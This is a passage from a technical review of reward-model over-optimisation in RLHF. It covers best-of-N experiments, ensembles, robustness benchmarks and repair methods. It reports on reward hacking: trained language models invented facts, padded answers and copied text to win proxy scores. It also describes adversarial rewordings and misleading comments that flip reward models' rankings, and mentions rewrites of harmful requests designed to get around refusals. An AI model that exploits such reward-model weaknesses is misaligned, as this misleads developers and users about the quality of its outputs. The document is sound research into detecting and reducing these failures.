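Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models: a gold model of 7 billion parameters trained on human preferences, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a language model of 1.4 billion. With clean labels, they found over-optimisation difficult to observe in best-of-N, even with 12,500 samples per prompt. They obtained similar curves, with clear falls in the gold reward, only after flipping a random 25 per cent of the labels, a rate meant to match the disagreement among human annotators.

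In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested the design with current reward models, which are far larger than those in the original experiment. They studied how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons M, which the original experiment had left open. Their gold model was Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

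They start from a theoretical ceiling. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The ceiling has two parts because either KL divergence or information can limit selection. A response that appears in no comparison looks average, so extra samples don't help once selection has used all the information in the comparisons.

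With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, for example, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.26, and this maximum stops rising when N reaches about 550. With ten times as many comparisons, the maximum is only a fifth higher, at 3.90, but it keeps rising until N reaches about 5,400. More preference data therefore allows a much larger N but adds little to the quality of the selected response.

The measurements are consistent with this. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest average gold score across all tested values of N. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this score, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A line in log M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, so the data show steeply diminishing returns but hardly establish the exact formula. For larger proxies, the √log M form fitted significantly better.

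These fits describe the height of the peak, not the fall after it. If a curve was still rising at N = 8,192, its last value counted as its peak. The theory also does not require a fall. An ideal proxy would score each response by its expected true reward given all the comparisons, and selecting harder on that score could never lower the expected true reward. A shortage of data by itself therefore produces a plateau. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must score some responses higher than its data justify.

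Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) also found a plateau in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, where they trained language models against proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters. By the end of training, between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score, yet the gold score fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. They attribute this small decline to the penalty on KL divergence, because the gold score fell further in an exploratory run with a looser penalty. Best-of-N has a built-in limit on KL divergence, which is at most about 4.5 nats at N = 256, the largest N they used for selection.

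Gold scores can be low even when they don't fall as N grows. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three proxies at values of N up to 405. The responses selected by the ordinary Bradley–Terry proxy had the highest proxy scores of the three and the lowest gold scores, so a developer who compared the proxies by their own scores would have chosen the worst one.

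In these experiments, true reward sometimes falls as N grows. The fall is clearest with small proxy reward models, noisy labels and thousands of samples. With good proxies and an N in the tens or hundreds, diminishing returns are more common.

### Same training data, different winners

The experiments so far test whether one proxy selects good responses, but not whether another proxy trained in the same way would have selected the same ones. The 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained at each size let us measure this, because some pairs differ in their pretraining seed and others only in their fine-tuning seed. The pretraining seed sets the network's starting weights and the sample of general text it learns from, while the fine-tuning seed affects only the later training on preferences.

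The table shows how often two of their largest reward models, with 3 billion parameters each, chose the same summary of a Reddit post.

| N | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

Agreement is far above chance but falls steadily as N grows, as one would expect if the top scores lie closer together in larger pools. Most of the disagreement arises even between models that share a pretraining run. At N = 16, changing only the fine-tuning seed changes the winner 43 per cent of the time. Larger models agree less often. Among models that share their pretraining, agreement at N = 16 is 70 per cent at 220 million parameters and 57 per cent at 3 billion. On assistant dialogues, it falls from 62 to 55 per cent.

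When reward models select different summaries, the scores they give to one another's selections help to show whether those summaries are worse or merely different. At N = 64, a 3-billion-parameter model scored the summaries it selected 2.21 points above a random one. Models with a different pretraining seed scored the same summaries 1.68 points above a random one, or 76 per cent of that gain. The share was also 76 per cent at N = 2. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the model that made the selection, and larger pools did not increase that fraction. The true loss may be greater, because all 25 models were trained on the same preference data and this comparison counts any error they share as quality.

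Reward models can score the same response differently even if they differ only in the last layer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models with separate scoring heads on the same frozen network, Google's Gemma-2B-it. The variance of the ten scores for a single response ranged from 3 to 14. Some of this variance may come from the constant that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves free. That constant does not affect the ranking, so the variance may overstate the instability that matters for selection.

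Reward models from different developers disagree in more systematic ways. Wang and colleagues trained proxies built on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 on comparisons from the same pool. They gave the Qwen proxy fewer comparisons so that both reached a rank accuracy of 79.8 per cent. Neither proxy checked facts, and the two rewarded different features in place of accuracy. When asked about laws, novels or towns that do not exist, the language models sometimes invented details and sometimes admitted uncertainty. The Qwen proxy scored the inventions 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than the admissions. The Llama proxy did not score inventions higher among the Qwen language model's responses.

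Training against the two proxies widened the difference. Language models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of these tests. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so in 17 to 30 per cent, but they also failed to answer most ordinary factual questions and often explained how to look up the answer instead.

Accuracy and loss on held-out pairs do not reveal which proxies will lead to over-optimisation. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies that differed only in their random seed. Some led to over-optimisation, but the one with the highest held-out loss did not. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss are equally robust, but their comparison covered a wide range of model and data sizes. Among nearly identical proxies, small differences in loss appear to carry little information about robustness. *Scaling Laws for Generative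 Reward Models* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy on familiar data does not by itself predict how well a reward model works in training.

### Using disagreement to find errors

If separately trained reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement is a warning sign. An ensemble uses several reward models to score each response and combines the scores into one. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to do this for k models with scores r₁, …, r_k:

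- the mean score
- the worst case, which is the lowest of the k scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty

The invented scores below show how the rules differ, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.16 | 1.0 | 1.15 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 4.6, 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.4 | −0.03 |
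| Bad answer that all five overrate | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 2.0 | 2.04 | 1.9 | 2.03 |

If the pool contains only the first two answers, the mean picks the bad one because one huge error outweighs four sensible scores. The worst case and the variance penalty pick the good answer. If the pool also contains the third answer, every rule picks it. The five models agree about that answer, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal that anything is wrong.

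Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five proxy reward models, each with 44 million parameters and trained on the same data with a different seed. They combined the proxies' scores by taking the mean, the worst case, or the mean minus a variance penalty. At N = 12,500, all three rules raised the gold score over the average single proxy, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with 25 per cent of the labels flipped. The mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy, but the other two rules did not over-optimise in either condition. Four or five members were enough, and the exact weight λ on the variance penalty mattered little.

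The effect on individual prompts is smaller than these percentages suggest. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice above a single proxy's choice on about 58 per cent of prompts, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The three rules were almost equal on this measure, with 57.8 per cent for the mean, 58.3 for the worst case and 58.2 for the variance penalty. With proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, the figure was 74 per cent for the variance penalty and 72 per cent for the mean. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using several models, and the cautious rules add protection when N is very large.

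Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data instead of a gold model's labels, and used a larger reward model as the judge. The table gives the share of Reddit posts on which the best of 64 summaries beat an ordinary one. Each ensemble averages the scores of its five members.

| Parameters per model | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
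|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Ensembles helped at every model size, and they helped more when their members were pretrained separately. But a single larger model did at least as well as an ensemble with a similar total number of parameters. Five models of 770 million parameters, 3.9 billion in total, won 85.0 per cent of the time, while one model of 3 billion won 85.3 per cent. Five of the smallest models did clearly worse than a single model of 770 million. A developer who already has the largest available model can still gain from an ensemble, though separate pretraining runs are expensive.

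In these tests the mean was usually the best method or close to it, which seems to conflict with its failure under noisy labels. The difference in N probably explains this. Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64 responses, which may not include one that a single model wildly overrates. A pool of 12,500 is much more likely to include one.

Ensembles need less computation when their members share parts of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several such designs, including one network with many scoring heads, a set of small add-on weights for each member, and a single model made by averaging the weights of several models. Sharing one pretrained network saves the most computation, but the members also share its errors. The table above suggests that this removes about half or more of an ensemble's benefit.

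Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models still make some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against such ensembles and looked for patterns in the output that the preference data did not justify. In the assistant data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became short and omitted numbers, leaving fewer details that could be wrong.

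Averaging the individual members changed little because they all produced the same habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models give usefully different scores to responses near the boundary between good and bad in their training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on responses far from that data. They conclude that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward model errors but do not eliminate it, whereas Coste and colleagues report that the cautious rules practically eliminate over-optimisation.

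The difference in design explains much of this. Random label flips give each proxy errors that depend partly on its seed, and an ensemble can detect such errors. Human preference data also contains patterns that every ensemble member learns. The list and length habits, however, came from training. Training can move a language model much further from its original output than best-of-64 selection, which can favour a list only if the model has already written one.

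### What a gold model cannot show about people

A gold model can reliably show the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels. Gao and colleagues note that it does not capture the gap between those labels and what people actually want. Annotators may prefer a response that only appears to meet their wishes. The paper's example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such judgements would give high scores to the appearance of grasping, so the experiment would record an improvement where a better-informed person would see a failure.

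The labels also follow simpler patterns than human ones. In the original experiment, the gold model's labels never contradicted one another. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, as often for clear-cut pairs as for close ones. Aouad and colleagues imitated human labelling more closely by flipping close pairs more often. This changed 33.6 per cent of their labels, and the √log M pattern still held. Both kinds of noise average out with enough data, but if annotators consistently favour confident or lengthy answers, the proxy learns that preference more thoroughly as the data grows.

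Results can look too good when the reward model being tested and the model judging it share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues measured less over-optimisation in their trained language models when the judge was a reward model trained on the same preference data than when it was PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those data. A gold model and its proxies are linked even more closely, because the proxies' only information about quality comes from the gold model.

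A gold model can also score responses too harshly or too generously, because it is a learned scorer like the proxy and a large N exposes it to unusual responses. On the riddle about holes and water, the gold model gave "pothole" 0.55 and "sponge" 0.48, although "sponge" is the standard solution. Some of the measured rise or fall at the top of the proxy's ranking may therefore come from the gold model's errors.

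Wang and colleagues average two gold models from different families, which makes an error specific to one model less likely to shape the results. The two models agree on 91.4 per cent of pairs. Language models from Google and Anthropic, used as outside judges, agreed with the average on 85 to 87 per cent of the pairs they decided. These checks cannot rule out a bias that all of the models share, and none of the judges was human.

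*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated human ratings of the same items to predict how much optimising against a given proxy will raise human ratings. The method applies to small KL divergences, so it covers mild selection but not the thousands of samples at which the gold-model curves start to fall.

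## Tests that change the text but not its quality

Gold-model experiments depend on a large reward model to stand in for people. Researchers can instead start with pairs of responses whose correct order they already know, change the text in a way that leaves the better response better, and check whether the reward model still ranks the pair correctly.

A symmetric test makes the same harmless change to both responses, such as adding typos, to measure how easily their ranking changes. An asymmetric test makes the worse response look better, for example with a confident tone or a neat layout, to identify surface features that can outweigh quality. Response C in the train example, which was wrong but long, courteous and tidy, would suit an asymmetric test.

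### Rewording a standard benchmark

RewardBench is a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 transformations to it. They compare rankings instead of scores, because extra quotation marks, for example, might justify a slightly lower score for both responses. If y_w is the better response, y_l is the worse one and a tilde marks the transformed text, a robust reward model should satisfy

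r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l) exactly when r(x̃, ỹ_w) > r(x̃, ỹ_l)

Nine of the transformations use fixed templates. They put quotation marks around the text, add spaces around punctuation, append a meaningless phrase or encode the prompt in a simple cipher. Ten imitate everyday noise, including typing errors, paraphrases, translation into Spanish and back, and letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets. The remaining nine target code, maths and safety. Some of these wrap a harmful request in text designed to get around a model's refusals.

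Wu and colleagues tested seven scalar reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters and three generative ones with 8 or 70 billion. All ranked in the top ten of their kind on RewardBench in December 2024. The table shows rank accuracy before and after eight of the changes for three of these models.

| Change | Same change to both? | Skywork-Reward 8B (scalar) | InternLM2 20B (scalar) | Skywork-Critic 70B (generative) |
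|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the text | Yes | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | Yes | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | Yes | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters | Yes | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Comment "bad" on every line of code | Yes | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| "Bad" on the correct code, "good" on the wrong code | No | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
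| The other response's code added after the end | No | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% | 99% → 49% |
| Maths answer formats swapped | No | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |

Quotation marks made almost no difference, but paraphrasing lowered these models' accuracy by 8 to 16 points. Replacing letters with look-alikes brought all three close to chance. The text looks the same to a person, but the substituted letters have different character codes, so the reward model receives something close to scrambled input.

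A change in accuracy gives only the minimum number of reversed rankings. A fall from 91 to 75 per cent means that at least 16 per cent of pairs changed order, and more did if any pairs went from wrong to right. Accuracy can also rise, as it did from 71 to 83 per cent for one scalar model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, when every text ended in a meaningless phrase.

The cipher tests suggest that reward models rank many pairs without using the question. With only the prompt in cipher, six of the seven scalar models still ranked 59 to 68 per cent of pairs correctly. Their accuracy was similar whether the cipher was common or rare on the internet, so they were probably not decoding the prompt. The responses alone must have contained enough clues to beat chance. The seventh model fell to 28 per cent with the common cipher and 19 per cent with the rare one.

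Accuracy fell most with asymmetric changes. Adding comments that labelled both programs "bad", which doesn't affect what the programs do, left most models' accuracy nearly unchanged. But when comments labelled the correct program "bad" and the wrong one "good", eight of the ten models chose the wrong program more often than the right one.

The maths problems in RewardBench let reward models use formatting to identify the correct response. The correct response always gives its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always gives it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one Skywork model's accuracy from over 95 to 73 per cent. Changes for the other nine models ranged from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 19. The swap also tended to lower the scores of correct responses and raise those of wrong ones, so part of the original accuracy depended on the format.

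Generative reward models were brittle too. Swapping the maths formats lowered the scores of all three by 5 to 15 points, and one with 70 billion parameters fell from 91 to 8 per cent on safety items after one of the rewrites of the harmful request. High accuracy on the original benchmark was a poor predictor of robustness. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations.

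### Training on paraphrases

If a reward model scores a response and its paraphrase differently, training can penalise the difference. Wu and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with numerical ratings, and had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each response. For a response y with rating s and paraphrase ỹ, their loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term penalises an inaccurate score, and the second, weighted by α, penalises a gap between the scores for the two versions. In the main tests, α was 10. If the rating is 3.0 and the model scores the original 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.7, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 2.5, so training concentrates on closing the gap.

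The table compares this regularised model with a standard one trained on the same ratings. The figures for transformed pairs combine all the transformations that apply to each part of RewardBench. Chat Hard contains conversations whose responses differ subtly, and Reasoning contains code and maths.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard, original pairs | Standard, transformed pairs | Regularised, original pairs | Regularised, transformed pairs |
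|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, regularisation cut the drop in accuracy from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs, and the rest came from a 3.6-point rise on the transformed pairs. On Safety, the regularised model was less accurate on both kinds of pair, so its smaller drop brought no benefit.

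Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on transformed pairs is the better measure, because a model can do well on the original benchmark by learning quirks such as the maths formats. Regularisation improved this accuracy on three of the four parts.

The benefit extended to changes that have little in common with paraphrasing. On Reasoning, the average drop across all transformations other than paraphrasing shrank from 21.9 to 16.6 points. The effect on paraphrases was uneven. The drop shrank from 11.8 to 3.9 points on Safety but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on Chat Hard, and it grew slightly on Reasoning.

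A simpler method adds the paraphrases to the training data with the same ratings as the originals. This also made the model more robust, but less so, with a drop of 12.9 points on Chat Hard.

### Searching for a change that reverses the ranking

In reWordBench, each change is fixed in advance, whichever reward model is under test. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead describes a search for changes that work against a particular model. It starts from a formal definition. Let h be the true human reward. A change preserves meaning if the responses keep their content and h still ranks y_w above y_l afterwards. A reward model has preference instability on a pair if at least one such change gives

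r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l) but r(x̃, ỹ_w) < r(x̃, ỹ_l)

This describes a worst case, because one successful change is enough. The theorem that errors larger than half the gap between the top two scores can change the winner also describes a worst case.

One search uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to paraphrase the words that most affect the scores, repeating until the ranking flips or 15 rounds have passed. Another, asymmetric search tries up to five pairs of phrases, adding a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. The table gives the results on 2,312 response pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about harmless replies. The flip rates cover only the pairs that the model ranked correctly before the edits.

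| Scalar reward model | Correct before the search | Flipped by paraphrasing | Flipped by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

After the paraphrase search, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model ranked only about 37 per cent of all the pairs correctly.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the same model's flip rates were 63 per cent for paraphrases and 85 per cent for added phrases. But it had ranked only 28 per cent of those pairs correctly before the text was changed, so most of its errors there were not caused by the search.

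Some of these changes probably alter quality. In one example, a person says they feel better when drunk. The original reply calmly suggests they may be using alcohol to cope with stress, while the paraphrase opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol their "go-to". An annotator could reasonably prefer the original. Adding a closing warning that the response may be misleading arguably makes it worse too. The flip rates therefore include some cases where a lower score was justified.

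The researchers then tried to detect altered pairs from the numbers inside the reward model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts these numbers into a much longer list of mostly zeros, where each nonzero entry is meant to represent one recognisable feature. They then trained a classifier on the absolute differences between the two responses' features in each pair.

This classifier detected paraphrased pairs from the Anthropic data with 92 to 95 per cent accuracy. When trained on the original internal numbers, it was 51 to 56 per cent accurate, barely better than guessing.

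GPT-4o wrote all the altered responses, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise GPT-4o's style. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, detection still worked, but accuracy for the larger Skywork model fell from 94.6 to 72.5 per cent.

Correcting the scores was harder than detecting the changes. For the larger Skywork model, a learned adjustment based on the sparse features restored the right order in 81 per cent of pairs flipped by added phrases, but in only 21 per cent of those flipped by paraphrases. Another method suppresses the features that altered text activates most strongly. On a fourth reward model, it corrected 35.4 per cent of paraphrase flips, compared with 34.8 per cent when randomly chosen features were suppressed. The instability under paraphrasing does not seem to come from a few identifiable features.

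### When the worse response looks better

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces an asymmetric test called RewardHackBench, built from 1,203 pairs of sound and flawed responses. For 784 of them, two New York attorneys drafted or revised questions and sound answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed versions average 1.01 times the length of the sound ones, so a preference for longer text cannot explain the results. The other 419 pairs come from RewardBench's Chat Hard section.

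The flaws fall into 13 types. They include citing authorities that do not exist or do not support the claim, omitting a necessary step of reasoning, agreeing too readily with the user, removing necessary caveats, answering a slightly different question, and hiding errors behind polished writing.

Liu and colleagues kept 967 pairs for testing and scored them with eight scalar reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. On average, the models scored the sound response higher in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs. The largest model, InternLM2 with 20 billion parameters, reached 79.9 per cent, behind Skywork models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

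Accuracy varied widely between types of flaw, which the averages do not show. For one type of broken reasoning, six of the eight models scored the sound response higher in every pair. When the flaw was missing caveats, GRM-Llama-3.2 3B did so in only 21 per cent of pairs and InternLM2 20B in 77 per cent.

Five of the eight models fell below 50 per cent on at least one type. Many of these results could be chance, because each type has only 46 to 134 test pairs. With 70 pairs, a model that guessed at random could score anywhere from about 38 to 62 per cent. Only two of the ten results below 50 per cent are clearly worse than guessing. These are the GRM model's result on missing caveats and the smallest Skywork model's score of 34 per cent on one type of false authority.

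### Length and layout

A different benchmark, RM-Bench, measures how much style can outweigh correctness. Its hard section pairs a correct, plainly written response with a wrong one that is more detailed or more heavily formatted. Liu and colleagues ran the same eight reward models on it.

On chat prompts, the eight models preferred the correct response in only 16.5 to 55.0 per cent of pairs, and seven of them chose the more elaborate wrong response more than two thirds of the time. They preferred the correct response in 25 to 52 per cent of pairs for code and 31 to 70 per cent for maths. For harmful requests where the correct response is a refusal, the figure was between 89 and 98 per cent.

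These chat results are far below the same models' averages on RewardHackBench, where the answers in most pairs have equal length and structure. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks cover different subjects, but it suggests that differences in length and layout lead to more errors than most of the subtler flaws do. A preference for detail isn't always an error, since a longer answer often contains more useful information, but in the hard pairs the more detailed answer contains a mistake.

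### Editing the scoring head

Liu and colleagues propose a repair, also called HARVE, that needs no further training. It changes only the head's weights η in the score η · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the network's internal representation.

They first collect pairs on which the reward model prefers the flawed response. For each type of flaw, they subtract the sound response's φ from the flawed one's and average the differences. The result is a direction in the space of internal numbers along which the model wrongly awards points. They combine the directions for the three or four types that the model handles worst and reduce η's weight along them:

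η_new = η − αPη

Here Pη is the part of η that lies along the unwanted directions, and α sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose a response's feature vector φ has only two entries, one for accuracy and one for confident tone, and the reward model weights them by η = (2, 1). A sound response with φ = (3, 1) scores 7, and a flawed one with φ = (2, 4) scores 8. The unwanted direction is the flawed response's φ minus the sound one's, (−1, 3), and the part of η along it is (−0.1, 0.3). Subtracting α times this part from η with α = 1 gives (2.1, 0.7), and both responses score 7. With α = 1.25, η becomes (2.125, 0.625), so the sound response scores 7 and the flawed one scores 6.75.

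Removing the unwanted part completely therefore leaves the average misranked pair tied. To reverse the ranking, the edit must also penalise what the model previously rewarded. Liu and colleagues chose values above 1 for all eight models, from 1.10 to 2.50. Such an edit could also penalise a sound response that shares these features.

On new pairs of the targeted types, preference for the sound response rose by 15 to 36 points. The average gain is 24 points in the paper's results table but 21.1 in its text. On the other types, five models improved and three got worse, by at most 1.9 points. Fine-tuning each reward model on a mix of the same pairs and general preference data always gave smaller gains on the targeted types.

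The repair also helped with length and layout, which it did not target. Chat accuracy on the hard section of RM-Bench rose for seven of the eight models, in one case from 17 to 54 per cent. Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so this test is not fully independent.

They also checked whether the edit only removes a preference for style. They estimated a style direction by comparing the longest quarter of sound responses with the shortest quarter. Removing this direction alone lowered accuracy on the targeted types by an average of 0.8 points. Removing only the rest of each unwanted direction raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. The errors therefore seem to involve style in combination with other features, so correcting for length alone would probably miss much of the problem.

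### Training on targeted rewrites

HARVE needs examples of each flaw it is meant to correct. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROME, a training method that does not require a list of misleading features. CROME assumes that a few qualities, such as factual accuracy and relevance, determine how good a response is, and that nothing else should affect the score.

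The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash first identifies the qualities that matter in an answer to a question. It then rewrites a response to make one of those qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite is paired with its original, and because it is known which of the two is better, the pair can be used to train the reward model to respond to that quality.

Other training pairs teach the model what to ignore. Srivastava and colleagues attach two existing responses to an unrelated question and label them as a tie. Neither response answers the question, so any difference in their scores must come from something other than relevant content. If the scores differ by Δ, the loss for a tied pair is

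−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

If two texts are equally good and each is labeled the better one half the time, the average Bradley-Terry loss is smallest, at 0.69, when their scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 when the scores differ by 1 and to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

The method raised the average RewardBench accuracy of scalar models built on three language models. Accuracy rose from 79.1 to 85.5 per cent with Gemma-2-9B, from 72.7 to 80.8 with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 65.5 to 72.5 with Gemma-2-2B. Most of the method's advantage over RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, came from the safety and reasoning categories. RRM did better on Chat Hard for two of the three models.

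Srivastava and colleagues also reproduced reWordBench, which had not yet been released. The transformations reduced the pairwise CROME model's accuracy by 19.8 per cent of its original value and the pairwise RRM model's by 21.5 per cent. Because these drops were similar, CROME's higher accuracy on transformed text came mostly from ranking the original pairs better.

### From prepared pairs to candidate pools

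In best-of-N, the reward model compares responses that one language model wrote to one prompt. Many of the changes in these tests would rarely appear among those responses. For example, language models seldom write look-alike letters, so a reward model that fails on them may still select well.

A misleading feature that occurs naturally matters much more, but test accuracy does not reveal how many of a language model's responses have it.

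Benchmark pairs usually have one clearly better response, so they do not reproduce the near-ties at the top of a large pool. They also do not capture how rewording the prompt changes the responses the language model writes.

Best-of-N trials of the repaired models avoid these problems. Wu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt, selected one with the regularised reward model and one with the standard model, and used Llama-3-70B to judge which was better. In a related test, they fine-tuned a language model on the selected responses. Across both tests, the judge preferred the regularised model's results in up to 59 per cent of cases.

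Language model judges tend to favour longer answers, so Wu and colleagues repeated the best-of-64 comparison on responses that differed in length by at most three tokens (words or parts of words). The regularised model still won 57 to 58 per cent of the time, on samples of 100 to 250 prompts. The judge, Llama-3-70B, had also written the paraphrases used in training, so it may have been somewhat biased towards the regularised model.

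Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar test on all 2,985 RewardBench prompts. They generated the responses with Gemma-2-9B and used GPT-4 to judge the selected ones. The last column leaves out ties.

| N | CROME's pick better | Standard model's pick better | Tie | CROME's share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
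| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

CROME selects better responses at every N tested, and its lead grows from 14 to 23 points as N increases. Srivastava and colleagues take these consistent gains as evidence that it is robust to rare misleading features, which larger pools are more likely to contain. But CROME consistently wins about two thirds of the comparisons that aren't ties, so these figures do not show that its advantage in those comparisons increases with N. The lead grows because ties become less common, probably because two reward models pick the same response less often from a larger pool.

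The safety results are better evidence that CROME helps at larger N. On harmful prompts from WildGuardTest, selection with CROME produced fewer harmful replies than with the standard reward model or RRM, and the difference widened as N increased. The language model refused harmless requests at a similar rate with all three reward models.

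## Measurements on real candidate answers with checkable results

The best-of-N trials of repaired reward models relied on language models to judge the selected responses. No judge is needed when researchers can compare a maths answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. They can collect a pool of answers to each problem, mark each answer right or wrong, and score it with a reward model. The counting formula from the gold-model experiments then gives the accuracy of best-of-N for every N up to the size of the pool. Researchers can use the same pool to test any number of reward models.

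The estimates become less certain as N approaches the size of the pool. With 32 answers per problem, accuracy at N = 32 depends only on the highest-scoring answer to each problem. With 512 problems, the standard error of that accuracy can reach 2.2 percentage points, so a small fall at the end of a curve may be due to chance.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) gave an early report of accuracy falling at large N. Its reward model was a 6-billion-parameter verifier trained to recognise correct solutions. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then declined, which the paper attributes to rare wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The main tests used 100 solutions per problem because this gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation.

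### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Gui and colleagues looked for such declines across many reward models at once. They used answers from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a public benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). PPE has 32 answers to each problem, written by Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B or GPT-4o mini. The five tasks each have about 512 problems:

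- MATH, competition mathematics
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions
- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions from many subjects
- MBPP+, short Python programs
- IFEval, instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count

Thirteen reward models with 1.8 to 340 billion parameters scored the answers, which gives 65 combinations of model and task. For each combination, Gui and colleagues calculated the tail excess, which is the share of correct answers among a problem's four highest-scoring answers minus the share among all 32, averaged over problems. If 16 of the 32 answers to a problem are correct and three of the top four are, the difference for that problem is 75 − 50 = 25 points. A negative tail excess means that, on average, the top four answers are correct less often than the full set.

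The tail excess was negative in only 6 of the 65 combinations, and all six were on MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Accuracy lost between best N and N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
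| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

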